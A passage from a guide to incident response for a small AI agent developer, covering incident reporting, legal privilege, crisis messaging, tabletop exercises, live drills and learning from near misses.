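The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency offers a more formal way to report attacks on AI systems. Its *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how AI companies can share information with the agency and its partners, and includes a checklist of what to send. Companies can mark the information to show how widely recipients may share it. The playbook is better suited to attacks on AI systems than to malfunctions. If Marram's agent deleted files with no attacker involved, a public catalogue such as the AI Incident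 Database would be a better place to describe the incident. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) also takes confidential reports from the public, through the portal linked from its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, and SB 53 encourages developers to report critical incidents with models below the threshold. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised summaries, which small companies could learn from.

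One reason companies hesitate to disclose is liability, since a frank account of what went wrong can help a customer's lawyer. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies that share technical signs of an attack in the way the act prescribes don't lose legal privilege by doing so, and the information is exempt from public-records requests. But the act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it, and the June House draft would extend it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Marram's lawyer should check that the act is in force before relying on it. It probably wouldn't cover a malfunction with no attacker.

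Legal privilege, which keeps communications with a lawyer out of court, is narrower than many founders assume. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a forensic firm's report. The bank's lawyers had directed the work, but the bank already had a contract with the firm for much the same services and would probably have commissioned a similar report anyway. Signing a retainer in advance is sensible, but it can create the same problem. Marram could have its lawyer commission a separate piece of work when it needs legal advice, and assume that everything in the ordinary incident document may become public. It should still write things down, because the response depends on that document and the underlying facts aren't privileged in any case.

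Customers are the other worry. Some will have contracts that forbid Marram to disclose anything about their systems, and none will want to learn about an incident from a database. Marram should tell affected customers before it reports to the database, and leave details that identify them out of the report. For an incident like Saturday's, sharing the package name and server address seems clearly worth the small risk. A full public account can wait until the company understands what happened.

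### What to say before the cause is known

Research on crisis communication mostly favours speaking early. *Stealing thunder* (Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005) found that people rated an organisation as more credible when it disclosed its own crisis than when someone else did so first, and that those who found it more credible also saw the crisis as less severe. In most experiments of this kind, people read a short text about a company they have no dealings with. Marram's customers have a contract, a product that may be failing and time to ask questions, so the effect may be larger or smaller for them. Disclosing first probably still makes the company more credible, because customers who find out for themselves will wonder what else it has kept quiet.

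A developer that speaks early risks being wrong about the cause. In *Sources of the continued influence effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, but a later correction stated that the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas when they explained the fire. They did so less often when the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

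If Marram announces on Saturday that a malicious package caused the incident and withdraws the claim on Tuesday without a better explanation, some customers will keep believing it. The chief executive should describe what happened and what the company has done, and say that the cause is unknown. A correction should withdraw the old explanation, give the new one, and go to everyone who received the first message.

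Admitting uncertainty does little damage to public trust if the statement is specific. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure lowered trust only slightly, while vaguer verbal statements lowered it more. "Between three and eight customers" is therefore better than "a number of customers", provided that Marram has grounds for the range.

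Apologies are harder to get right. Coombs and Holladay (2008), in *Comparing apology to equivalent crisis response strategies*, found that expressions of sympathy and offers of compensation protected a company's reputation about as well as an apology. In *Apologies and Legal Settlement*, Robbennolt (2003) asked people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and then offered a settlement. Of those who received no apology, 52% were inclined to accept, compared with 73% of those who received a full apology that took responsibility and 35% of those who received only sympathy. The first study measured reputation among onlookers, while the second measured an injured person's willingness to settle. Marram will usually be writing to people in the injured person's position.

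Before the cause is known, Marram can still apologise fully for what it knows it did. It chose to disable package installation, and customers' tasks are failing because of that choice. A message at 12:30 could be:

> We turned off package installation in the agent at 10:45 this morning, and some of your tasks will fail until we turn it back on. We are sorry for the disruption. One of our test machines contacted a server we don't recognise, and we don't yet know why. The test machine held no customer code. We have checked a week of traffic from the live product and found no contact with that server. We are still checking whether anyone misused two of our keys, which we have now revoked. You don't need to do anything at the moment. We will write again by 6 p.m., even if we have nothing new.

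Marram leaves "your data is safe" out of the message because it can't know that until it has finished checking the keys. The head of engineering checks the message for accuracy before the sales and support manager sends it. The lawyer should see it too if she can reply within 20 minutes, but Marram shouldn't delay the message if she can't. If the checks later show that someone read customers' emails, Marram can say so without contradicting what it wrote on Saturday.

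## Planned exercises, from table discussion to live drill

Marram's monthly and quarterly checks show whether the phones ring and the backups restore. The company also needs exercises, in which staff practise responding to an invented emergency, to find out whether eight people can work together while a customer is demanding answers. NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, written in 2006 for US government agencies, distinguishes exercises, which examine a plan and the people who have to carry it out, from tests, which measure a system, for example by timing how long it takes to reach everyone on a call list.

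### From a walk-through to a full-scale exercise

The US government's exercise manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), divides exercises into discussions, where people describe what they would do, and operations, where they do at least some of it in real time. The table applies this division to Marram. The hours are estimates of total staff time, including preparation.

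| Exercise | What people do | What it tests | Hours | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | Read a runbook aloud together, step by step | Whether the steps make sense and everyone knows their part | 5 | How people decide when facts are missing |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through their response as news of an invented incident arrives | Decisions, authority and communication | 20 | Whether the tools work, and how long they take |
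| Single-function drill | Carry out one procedure with the real tools | One skill and one tool | 2 | Whether people coordinate |
| Live drill of several functions | Handle alerts, containment and messages together on a test system | Coordination in real time | 30 | How customers and suppliers will behave |
| Full-scale exercise | Work through a whole response with outside organisations | Nearly everything in the plan | Over 100 | How people react when the damage is real |

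A **live drill** is any exercise in which people use the real tools, alerts and procedures, and it may cover one function or several. HSEEP's term for one that covers several is "functional exercise". According to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a full-scale exercise needs more support than any other type. For Marram, it would mean getting the cloud provider, the forensic firm and a large customer together on the same day, which is probably not worth the trouble.

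NIST recommends training people first, then holding a tabletop exercise, and only then moving on to operations. This order makes sense for a big exercise, but Marram shouldn't put off small drills until its tabletop exercises are done. An engineer who says "I'd restore the previous model" in a tabletop exercise might discover in a two-hour drill that she can't.

NIST's tabletop exercises last two to four hours for senior managers and two to eight for operational staff, and take at least a month to plan. NIST wants the two groups to practise separately before practising together. At Marram the two groups are largely the same people, so one shorter session is enough.

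### What Google and nuclear plants do

Google's engineers practise with a role-play they call the "Wheel of Misfortune". One engineer plays the person on call, and a colleague announces an alert. The engineer says what she would check or change, and the colleague tells her what she would see. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*, a chapter about Google's methods, suggests recreating real past incidents. These take little work to prepare, because somebody already knows what was in the logs and what caused the incident. Marram's five technical staff could do this for half an hour a month.

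Google also runs company-wide disaster tests on its production systems. At first it considered some of these tests too risky to run. Teams then worked on the underlying weaknesses, and Google now runs many of the tests automatically and considers them uninteresting. This is Google's own account and it gives no figures, but the method is easy to copy. If Marram's engineers are afraid to revoke the release key on a working day, they have found a weakness to fix before running a drill.

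The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission strengthened its rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and they have since required each nuclear plant site to exercise its emergency plan every two years. Inspectors watch the exercise, then check whether the plant's own critique included the mistakes they saw. The commission has also scored each plant on how well its staff classify emergencies, notify state and local authorities, and recommend measures such as evacuation. The score is the percentage of these actions that staff carried out correctly and on time over two years of drills, exercises and real events. A score below 90% leads to extra inspections.

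A percentage is no use to a company that times only four actions a year, because one miss would lower it from 100% to 75%. Marram can still borrow the definition of success, which is a named action, a deadline and a standard for doing it correctly. It can also ask an outsider to watch an exercise and then read the company's review of it.

### Designing one exercise

*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 15 studies, recommends choosing one main aim for an exercise early, because every later choice depends on it. Most of the exercises in those studies had several aims. One of the studies, which draws on 31 tabletop exercises, advises planners to start from weaknesses that earlier exercises exposed and build the scenario around them.

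Marram's obvious weakness is its dependence on two founders who often travel together. Its first tabletop exercise could test whether the team, with both founders out of reach, can limit a harmful agent within ten minutes of the first clear sign and hand over command properly when a founder returns.

The scenario can be short, as NIST warns that participants spend their time dissecting long, detailed ones. Marram's is two sentences long: "It is Thursday evening, and an update to the agent went out at noon. Both founders are on the same flight." Chambers and colleagues also found support for making scenarios realistic, including by naming real organisations and leaving some of the early information ambiguous.

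Participants learn the rest of the scenario through **injects**, pieces of new information they receive during the exercise. HSEEP lists ten details to record for each one. Marram needs to record only the time, the sender, the recipient, the message and the response it hopes to see. The organisers can also prepare a contingency inject, a spare message to send if the team misses something important. If the team acts earlier than expected, the organisers note the time and let the team continue.

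The facilitator delivers the injects and keeps the discussion moving. At Marram, the facilitator should be the head of engineering, who can answer questions about what would appear in the logs. Chambers and colleagues recommend specific questions with a time limit, such as "Do you stop the agent now? You have two minutes." These are harder to evade than an open question like "How would you respond?"

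An observer writes down what people do and when. An engineer from the start-up that shares Marram's night cover would be a good choice, since an outsider will notice habits everyone at Marram takes for granted. Participants may be less willing to risk mistakes in front of senior people, as one study in the review found. Marram can't send its founders to another room for the whole session, but the facilitator can ask the engineers to answer first.

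HSEEP also tells planners to agree beforehand on how to stop an exercise, so that it doesn't interfere with a real emergency. At Marram, anyone can end an exercise by saying "real incident". The engineer on call keeps her phone on, and every practice message begins with EXERCISE in case somebody sends one to a customer.

### A 90-minute tabletop exercise

The first ten minutes are for the rules and the scenario. The chief executive then leaves the room until minute 54 and can read only the shared incident document. The six remaining players are the four engineers, the sales and support manager and the finance manager.

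| Minute | Time in the story | Inject | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5:40 p.m. | A customer emails support: the agent deleted some test files, which the customer has restored | Support tells the engineer on call, who grades it level 3 |
| 16 | 5:50 p.m. | The engineer on call gets an alert: mass deletions at three customers | The engineer raises the incident to level 1 and stops the agent |
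| 22 | 6:00 p.m. | Both founders' phones go to voicemail | The named alternate says aloud that she is in command |
| 30 | 6:15 p.m. | A customer phones support: its live database is gone and the agent is still running | The operations lead ends background tasks; support sends instructions for revoking keys |
| 38 | 6:30 p.m. | The operations lead learns that the previous model makes the same deletions on a test machine | The service stays closed, and the team adds possible causes to its list |
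| 46 | 6:50 p.m. | A customer posts online that hackers have broken into Marram, and two others ask if it is true | Within ten minutes, the communications lead drafts a message that gives the known facts and says the cause is unknown |
| 54 | 7:10 p.m. | The chief executive joins and tells an engineer to restart the agent for the largest customer | The engineer refers the request to the commander, who refuses a restart and gives a proper handover |
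| 62 | 7:30 p.m. | The lawyer asks when Marram first knew that customers had lost personal data | The planner finds the time in the incident document |

The scenario's clock jumps between injects, so the observer times decisions in real minutes. Three customers have lost files, and the service closes automatically only at five, so somebody has to decide to stop the agent. If nobody has done so by minute 26, the facilitator uses a contingency inject in which a fourth customer has lost its files. The lawyer's question matters because GDPR treats accidental loss of personal data as a breach.

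One detail is specific to AI. If an engineer asks to rerun the task that caused the deletions, the head of engineering should say that the task now runs correctly, because a rare fault usually doesn't recur on a rerun.

The last 20 minutes are for a debrief. NIST suggests asking people what they did well, where they need more training and which parts of the plan need updating. Chambers and colleagues describe a second discussion a few weeks later, when people have had time to think. A later section covers reviews in detail.

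Suppose the observer's notes show that the team stopped the agent in seven minutes, three minutes under the limit. But support took 14 minutes to find the instructions for revoking keys, and the engineer began the restart because the chief executive asked for it. The team had also relied on being able to restore an earlier model in 45 minutes, but it learns in the debrief that only the head of engineering has ever done it.

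### A 30-minute live drill

Marram can follow this with a live drill in which another engineer restores the previous model on a test server. The head of engineering watches but is not allowed to help. The engineer knows the drill will happen this week, but not when.

The 45-minute target is for the live service. Marram expects to need about 20 of those minutes to move customers to the restored model, so the drill covers the other 25.

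| By minute | What the engineer has done |
|---|---|
| 3 | Answered an alert marked EXERCISE and opened the runbook |
| 7 | Found the right weights, prompts, settings and tool code |
| 18 | Copied the model to the test server and loaded it |
| 25 | Confirmed the version and run 20 standard tasks |
| 30 | Talked through the result with the observer |

Copying will take most of the time. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 60 gigabytes and takes ten minutes to copy at 100 megabytes a second. If the backup is in slower storage and copies at a quarter of that speed, copying alone takes 40 minutes, and Marram cannot meet its target however skilled the engineer is.

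The test server holds no customer data and no keys to the live product. The head of engineering stops the drill if a command names a live machine, and otherwise ends it at minute 25 whether or not the model is running. Marram most needs to know which step the engineer couldn't finish, so the time limit holds even though letting the engineer finish would be kinder. For example, the weights might load but the tool code might be missing because somebody saved it under a different version number.

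Twenty successful tasks show only that the model loads and can use its tools, and the drill doesn't test whether the engineer could restore the model at 3 a.m. The drill can still replace one of the four restores in the upkeep calendar, since it checks the backup as well as the engineer.

A reasonable programme for Marram would be two tabletop exercises, four single-function drills and a monthly role-play for the five technical staff. This would take 78 hours a year, about 0.5% of the company's working time, and cost $4,680 at $60 an hour. If that is too much, Marram should drop some role-plays before it drops any drills, because the drills take only eight hours.

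### Exercises built around AI

In June 2024 the US government held its first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. CISA brought more than 50 specialists from companies and agencies, including OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and the FBI, to a Microsoft office in Virginia for four hours. They worked through an attack on a system that uses AI, focusing on how their organisations would share information and work together.

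A second exercise brought in companies that use AI in critical infrastructure. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercise tested a draft of the collaboration playbook that the agency published in 2025.

The published results are mostly descriptive. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) quotes a participant who valued the chance to discuss current and future threats. A CISA official told Axios that the exercise helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact in an AI incident. A small company can get part of that benefit by calling its own suppliers. CISA's announcements give no response times or scores, so outsiders can't tell how well the participants did or whether the second group did better than the first.

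In-Q-Tel offers a 60-minute role-play about an AI failure, which is closer to Marram's scale. As Brennen describes it, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are relying on it to judge a video that could have grave geopolitical consequences. Nobody has attacked the tool, but the players must decide whether to keep using it. Brennen's presentation reports no results. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported exercises, which a later section describes.

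Any company should practice deciding whether to withdraw a system. Gesser, Gressel and colleagues, in *The Value of AI Incident Response Plans and Tabletop Exercises*, advise companies to work through this decision so that executives don't face it for the first time in a real incident. They are lawyers at a firm that advises companies on such plans, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They also cite New York's financial regulator, which warned in 2021 that a chief executive should not be testing the plan for the first time during a ransomware attack. Marram's chief executive should therefore command the second tabletop exercise of the year from the start.

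Marram doesn't have to write every exercise itself. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* notes that CISA published the scenario document from the June 2024 exercise, which has three modules. CISA also offers free tabletop packages with blanks for the organisation's name and the date, such as the one it updated for financial services (CISA, 2024). These save time on the rules, agenda and feedback forms.

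The scenarios need more work. Chambers and colleagues point out that a ready-made exercise reaches more groups but may lose realism. CISA's AI exercises cover cyberattacks and cooperation between large organisations, while Marram's most likely incident is a faulty update with no attacker. The company could keep the structure of a ready-made exercise and write new injects based on its own logs.

### Whether exercises improve real responses

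Most of the evidence comes from health and emergency services. Researchers there often use a four-part scale to assess whether people liked the training, whether they learned from it, whether they behaved differently at work, and whether results improved. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) applied this scale to 13 studies of tabletop exercises for events such as bombings and bus crashes. Ten of the studies measured participants' reactions and ten measured learning. Eight scored performance during the exercise, such as how accurately people sorted casualties by urgency. Only two looked for changed behaviour afterwards, and only three looked for results such as changes in the organisation.

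Only one of the 13 studies was a randomised trial. One study retested knowledge after a week, but Marram might go months between serious incidents.

The best evidence that exercises help in a real emergency comes from Britain. In one of the studies, 125 hospital staff, ambulance staff and emergency planners rehearsed the response to a combined suicide bombing and gun attack. Soon afterwards, in May 2017, a suicide bomber attacked a concert at Manchester Arena, and participants later reported using what they had learned. Prashanth and colleagues treat this as a rare natural observation that can't establish cause, since the study had no comparison group. People who have just lived through a disaster may also overestimate how much their training helped.

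The public inquiry's 2022 report on the emergency response to the same attack found that a large police-led exercise a year before it had exposed poor communication between the police control room and the other emergency services. The organisations had not fixed the problem, and it recurred on the night of the bombing.

Other reviews give little more reason for confidence. Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues examined 29 papers in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (2023) and concluded that exercises are undoubtedly an excellent tool for improving disaster planning and response. They also called for more rigorous evaluation. The papers relied heavily on questionnaires, debriefs and tests after the exercise, which can show that participants found it useful but can't support so firm a conclusion about real disasters.

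The design advice from Chambers and colleagues has a similar weakness. Only six of their 15 studies gave enough information to meet more than half of the items on a quality checklist, and many of the lessons are reflections by people who designed the exercises. The advice is sensible, but it rests more on practical experience than on experiments.

Marram's staff will therefore probably know the plan better and feel more confident after an exercise. It is much less certain that they will respond better to a real incident, and confidence without skill could make them slower to ask for help. The case for exercises is stronger when their purpose is to find faults. If a drill shows that the backup takes 40 minutes to copy, Marram can move it to faster storage. That would make the next restore quicker even if everyone has forgotten the drill, but someone has to make the change.

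### When exercises become theatre

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for disaster plans that organisations write for catastrophes they have little experience of and little real ability to control. These plans serve mainly to persuade others that the organisation can handle the danger. The oil industry had such plans for a huge spill in Alaska before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. An exercise can also serve mainly to reassure others if participants rehearse only the parts of a plan that are sure to work.

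*Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises in emergencies* (Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) reports related complaints from interviews with 23 Iranian health managers who had run exercises. Some said leaders treated drills as a performance or as unnecessary. The managers also mentioned weak scenarios, poor evaluation and no plan to correct what went wrong. The interviews can't show how common these problems are, even in Iran, but the incentive to treat drills as a performance exists elsewhere too. A large customer may ask Marram whether it exercises its response plan every year, and an easy exercise lets the company answer yes.

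An exercise that everyone passes is also weak evidence of readiness. Suppose Marram has an even chance of being ready for a serious incident. In an easy exercise, a ready team would pass 99% of the time and an unready one 90%, so a pass raises the chance that Marram is ready from 50% to only 52%. In a harder exercise, where a ready team passes 80% of the time and an unready one 20%, a pass raises it to 80%. The harder exercise is more informative, even though a ready team will sometimes fail it.

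Surprise is one way to make an exercise harder. Nuclear plant staff came to expect every exercise to end in a release of radiation, so in 2011 the regulator began requiring more varied scenarios, including some with no release. Marram could likewise include a false alarm, or an incident that never rises above level 3. Unannounced drills need more care in a company of eight. A drill at 3 a.m. deprives somebody of a night's sleep, and if it happens often, people will start to suspect that real alerts are drills. One night drill a year, with the next morning off, is probably enough.

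Exercises with real tools expose mistakes that a discussion can hide, and an outside observer has less reason to be polite about them. Neither helps much if people are afraid to fail. Under HSEEP, participants in a tabletop exercise should know that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment", which seems to conflict with the nuclear industry's use of scores. Marram can reconcile the two by recording times and errors against the runbook, without ranking its staff. For example, when the engineer obeyed the chief executive and began a restart, the failure was partly due to a rule that nobody had practised using against a founder.

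The founders should also expect some failures. If Marram finds nothing to fix in two exercises in a row, the partner start-up should write the next one.

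## Using minor real events as drills

Marram can also practise on real faults. In a typical year it might have 30 minor events (incidents at levels 3 and 4), each of which one engineer can usually fix in an hour or two. A few times a year, Marram could instead declare one an incident and run the full procedure, with a commander, a written log, regular updates and a review. Some of these events barely meet the company's definition of an incident because they don't really need a coordinated response, but the team would coordinate anyway for practice.

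### From parades to software faults

In the incident response chapter of its reliability workbook, Google advises declaring incidents "early and often", mainly for speed. It argues that an early declaration in the Google Home failure would have prevented miscommunication between two groups of developers, and says that in its experience managed incidents end sooner, though it gives no figures. In the chapter's separate advice on drills, Google suggests treating a minor problem as a major one, so that a team can practice its procedures and tools on a real problem with little at stake.

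Emergency services already used incident command for events that weren't emergencies. FEMA's *National Standard Curriculum Training Development Guidance* (2005) recommends it for preplanned events as well as emergencies. FIRESCOPE, the coalition of California fire agencies that designed the system, applies it to parades, county fairs, funerals and prescribed burns (fires lit on purpose) in *ICS for Planned Events* (2015). Every event has a commander, and planners may have weeks to prepare. FIRESCOPE wants the events to run well and doesn't describe them as practice, but Campus Safety Magazine's *With NIMS and ICS, Practice Makes Perfect* (2009) calls everyday events such as concerts and fairs the best way to learn the system.

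The idea reached software at about the same time. Everything Sysadmin's *Incident Command for IT* (2005), a short post about a talk by the consultant Brent Chapman, recommends using incident command for office moves, upgrades and new releases, so that a team is more comfortable with it when an outage comes. A minor fault is a slightly harder test than a planned move because it is unscheduled, so somebody has to notice it and responders have to drop other work.

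PagerDuty usually leaves a small incident to one engineer and instead trains commanders in a weekly session called Failure Friday, when staff break part of the system on purpose and a trainee takes command. This guarantees regular practice, but someone has to prepare each session, which is easier for a company with dozens of engineering teams than for one with five technical staff.

### Choosing an event

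Marram uses five rules:

1. The harm is small and has stopped, or the customer can easily reverse it.
2. Somebody has a real decision to make.
3. At least one person takes a role they have not held before.
4. The commander sets an end time at the start, no more than 90 minutes away.
5. Practice ends at once if a second customer is affected, if anyone loses data they can't restore, or if there is any sign of an intruder.

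The second rule excludes most minor events. If a button in the agent's menu breaks, an engineer fixes it and a commander has nothing to decide. Grafana Labs' *Why you should embrace more incidents (seriously!)* (2025) recommends starting with common, easy incidents whose runbooks already cover the difficult parts. These suit someone's first time as commander, but after that they mostly teach people to follow a runbook. Grafana Labs sells incident software, so it benefits when companies declare more incidents.

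When practice ends under the fifth rule, the response continues. The trainee hands command to the chief executive with a proper briefing, the log stays open, and the commander grades the incident again. Anyone can end practice by saying "stop practice". The phrase for ending an invented exercise, "real incident", would cause confusion here because the event is real from the start. For the same reason, messages about it never carry the word EXERCISE, which might lead a colleague to ignore them.

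### Fourteen deleted files

At 10:10 on a Tuesday morning, a customer emails support to complain that the agent deleted 14 files from a test project. The customer has already restored them. Marram's first tabletop exercise opened with almost the same email, but this time the team has to find a real log and reply to a real customer.

The finance manager is incident commander for the first time. The engineer on call leads operations, and the sales and support manager handles communications and keeps the log. The chief executive does not take part but can be reached if needed.

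| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:14 | The support manager rings the engineer on call, who grades the incident level 3 |
| 10:20 | The engineer declares it and hands over command; the finance manager sets an end time of 11:50 |
| 10:26 | The engineer starts looking for the task that deleted the files |
| 10:30 | The commander puts this customer's agent in read-only mode and leaves the other customers' agents alone |
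| 10:32 | The support manager sends the customer a first update |
| 10:36 | The customer replies that a second test project lost files too, and that these are also back |
| 10:40 | A second engineer starts searching other customers' logs for similar deletions |
| 10:45 | The engineer on call finds the task |
| 11:02 | The support manager sees the customer's reply; the commander checks the fifth rule and continues the practice |
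| 11:10 | The second engineer reports no similar deletions at other customers in the past week |
| 11:20 | The engineer on call explains the cause: the agent mistook the customer's folder for its own temporary files |
| 11:35 | The commander keeps read-only mode on until the repair is live, and ends the practice |

The commander made her main decision at 10:30, before anyone knew whether other customers were losing files. Putting everyone in read-only mode would have interrupted 200 customers because of one complaint, while doing nothing would have left this customer at risk. She chose the middle option and sent someone to find out whether it was enough. The engineer can make the repair the next day as routine work, by adding a rule to the software around the model that makes the agent ask before deleting any file it didn't create. Because the rule doesn't depend on the model's behavior,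 the engineer can test it without hundreds of runs.

Handling the fault normally would have taken the engineer about an hour and a half and the support manager 15 minutes. Running it as a drill took three people 75 minutes each and the second engineer half an hour, and all four then spent 20 minutes on a review. The drill used 5 hours 35 minutes of staff time, 3 hours 50 minutes more than usual, which costs $230 at $60 an hour.

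For that money, Marram found two faults in its procedure. The first was that finding the right task took 19 minutes. The customer had given a project name and a local time, but Marram's logs list tasks by number and record times in Coordinated Universal Time. A tabletop exercise could miss this delay because the facilitator tells the engineer what the log contains. If six customers complained at once, one engineer would need nearly two hours to find all their tasks at this pace.

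The second fault was in the support software, which marks a ticket as solved when somebody answers it and then hides it from the main list. The customer's reply about the second project therefore went unseen for 26 minutes, and a missed reply could as easily have been about a live database. A tabletop exercise can't lose a message this way, because a facilitator hands each inject directly to a person. Marram can fix both faults in an afternoon by adding the task number to every message the agent sends and changing one setting in the support software.

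### The cost of declaring too often

Six events like this one would take about 23 extra hours a year and cost $1,380, less than a third of what the exercise programme costs. If Marram treated all 30 minor events this way, it would spend 115 hours and $6,900, more than the whole programme costs. These figures leave out the time people need to get back into the work they dropped. Grafana Labs wants companies to declare more incidents, but it accepts that they don't need a full review for each one and suggests setting limits on time and frequency.

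A practice event also occupies people who might be needed elsewhere. FIRESCOPE warns that assigning too many resources to a planned event can reduce an agency's readiness for everything else. Marram therefore keeps the backup on-call person out of any practice, and cancels the practice if another incident begins.

Frequent declarations can also make people slower to react. Great Circle's *When declaring an incident becomes everyone's favorite workaround* describes how staff respond less urgently to a real emergency once they expect another false alarm. The warning comes from Chapman's consulting firm, and Chapman was promoting wider use of incident command two decades earlier. If Marram had two serious incidents a year and sent all staff the same call for six practice events, only one call in four would be serious. Practice events should keep the ordinary level 3 call, which goes to one engineer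 during working hours. They then don't test whether people wake up at night, but the monthly phone checks already do that.

Chapman, who used to run incident management at Slack, worries mainly about people who declare incidents to get resources. A manager might do it to move a problem to the top of another team's list, or an account team might do it to get engineers for a sales demonstration. Declaring an incident is the fastest way to get this help, and others copy it when they see that it works. Chapman argues against requiring a manager's approval for each declaration because this also slows down real incidents, when people who are unsure whether a problem is bad enough already hesitate too long. He would rather give staff another way to get what they want, such as a quick procedure for urgent requests.

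This is an opinion based on consulting work, not measurements, but it matches most people's experience of offices. The temptation is probably weaker in a company of eight, where the support manager can walk over to the head of engineering and ask. Marram could promise to answer any urgent request by the end of the morning. The five rules also need careful wording, because they govern only the choice of practice events. Anyone may still declare an incident they believe is real, without asking permission or justifying it afterwards. Chapman suggests looking back over the last dozen incidents and asking whether each was an emergency or declaring an incident was just easier, which Marram could do in a ten-minute conversation twice a year.

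### What people learn from near misses

A small failure lets a team practise its procedure and may also teach it something about its product. Aviation has the longest experience of trying to learn from small failures. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, according to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

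The reporting system opened in 1976 to fill this gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send in accounts of anything that worried them. NASA runs it because, unlike the aviation regulator, NASA doesn't punish anyone. The *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts screen each report within five working days and that staff remove the reporter's identity. The regulator waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report a violation within ten days, provided that it was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was their first in five years.

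The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. These figures are good evidence that people will report small failures when it is safe to do so, but weaker evidence that the reports prevent accidents. NASA calls the number prevented "unknowable". Marram's founders should never count declared incidents against anyone. Grafana Labs says that if a promotion depends on having few top-priority incidents, people rate incidents as lower priority or deal with them out of sight.

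Without guidance, people often draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

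How people describe a near miss seems to affect how carefully they act afterwards. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur took more risk afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Marram should therefore record the deleted files in its log as "The agent deleted files it didn't create, and this customer happened to have copies." "The customer restored everything in five minutes" describes the same incident but suggests that the safeguards work.

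These experiments used hypothetical decisions, but airline records show a similar pattern. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found, in data from 1990 to 2007, that airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warning signs. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from a near miss when it belonged to a familiar category that the industry knew had caused accidents before.

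Georgetown's example of overlooked near misses is Southwest Flight 1455, which ran off a short runway at Burbank in March 2000, crashed through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had used a steep, fast approach that had worked before. AI developers may be especially likely to overlook near misses that look harmless, because their products are new and they have few familiar categories to go by.

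Managers can probably help staff recognise near misses. A study of two decades of in-flight problems on unmanned NASA missions found that the agency recognised near misses more often when its leaders emphasised safety and the significance of the project, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. Chapman adds a kind of near miss that companies tend to celebrate. When one brilliant engineer repairs a failing system at 3 a.m., managers thank her and rarely ask what would have happened if she had been on holiday. At Marram, that question is worth asking after any minor event that only the head of engineering could fix.

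None of these studies tested whether running a small fault through the whole procedure helps a team. They examined what people conclude from near misses, and provide little evidence on whether a finance manager commands better the second time. Direct support comes from practitioners. Google has long experience but publishes no comparison. In *The Hidden Value of Declaring Lower Severity Incidents*, the chief executive of FireHydrant, another incident-software vendor, compares minor incidents to the shorter races a runner needs before a marathon. He predicts faster responses at every severity level, but also gives no data.

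Research closer to AI is at an early stage. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) concludes that cybersecurity still lacks a shared definition of a near miss and datasets for studying them. *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (Shrishak, 2023) proposes that AI developers report near misses as airlines do. The evidence justifies spending a few hours every other month on these drills, since the practice takes little effort and finds faults in the procedure even if nobody's skills improve. It would not justify formal treatment of every small fault.

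### Why accident ratios prove little

A broader and much older claim is that fixing enough small faults will prevent disasters. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio of one major injury to 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety trainers have drawn it as a triangle ever since, and many concluded that fewer accidents at the bottom must mean fewer major injuries at the top.

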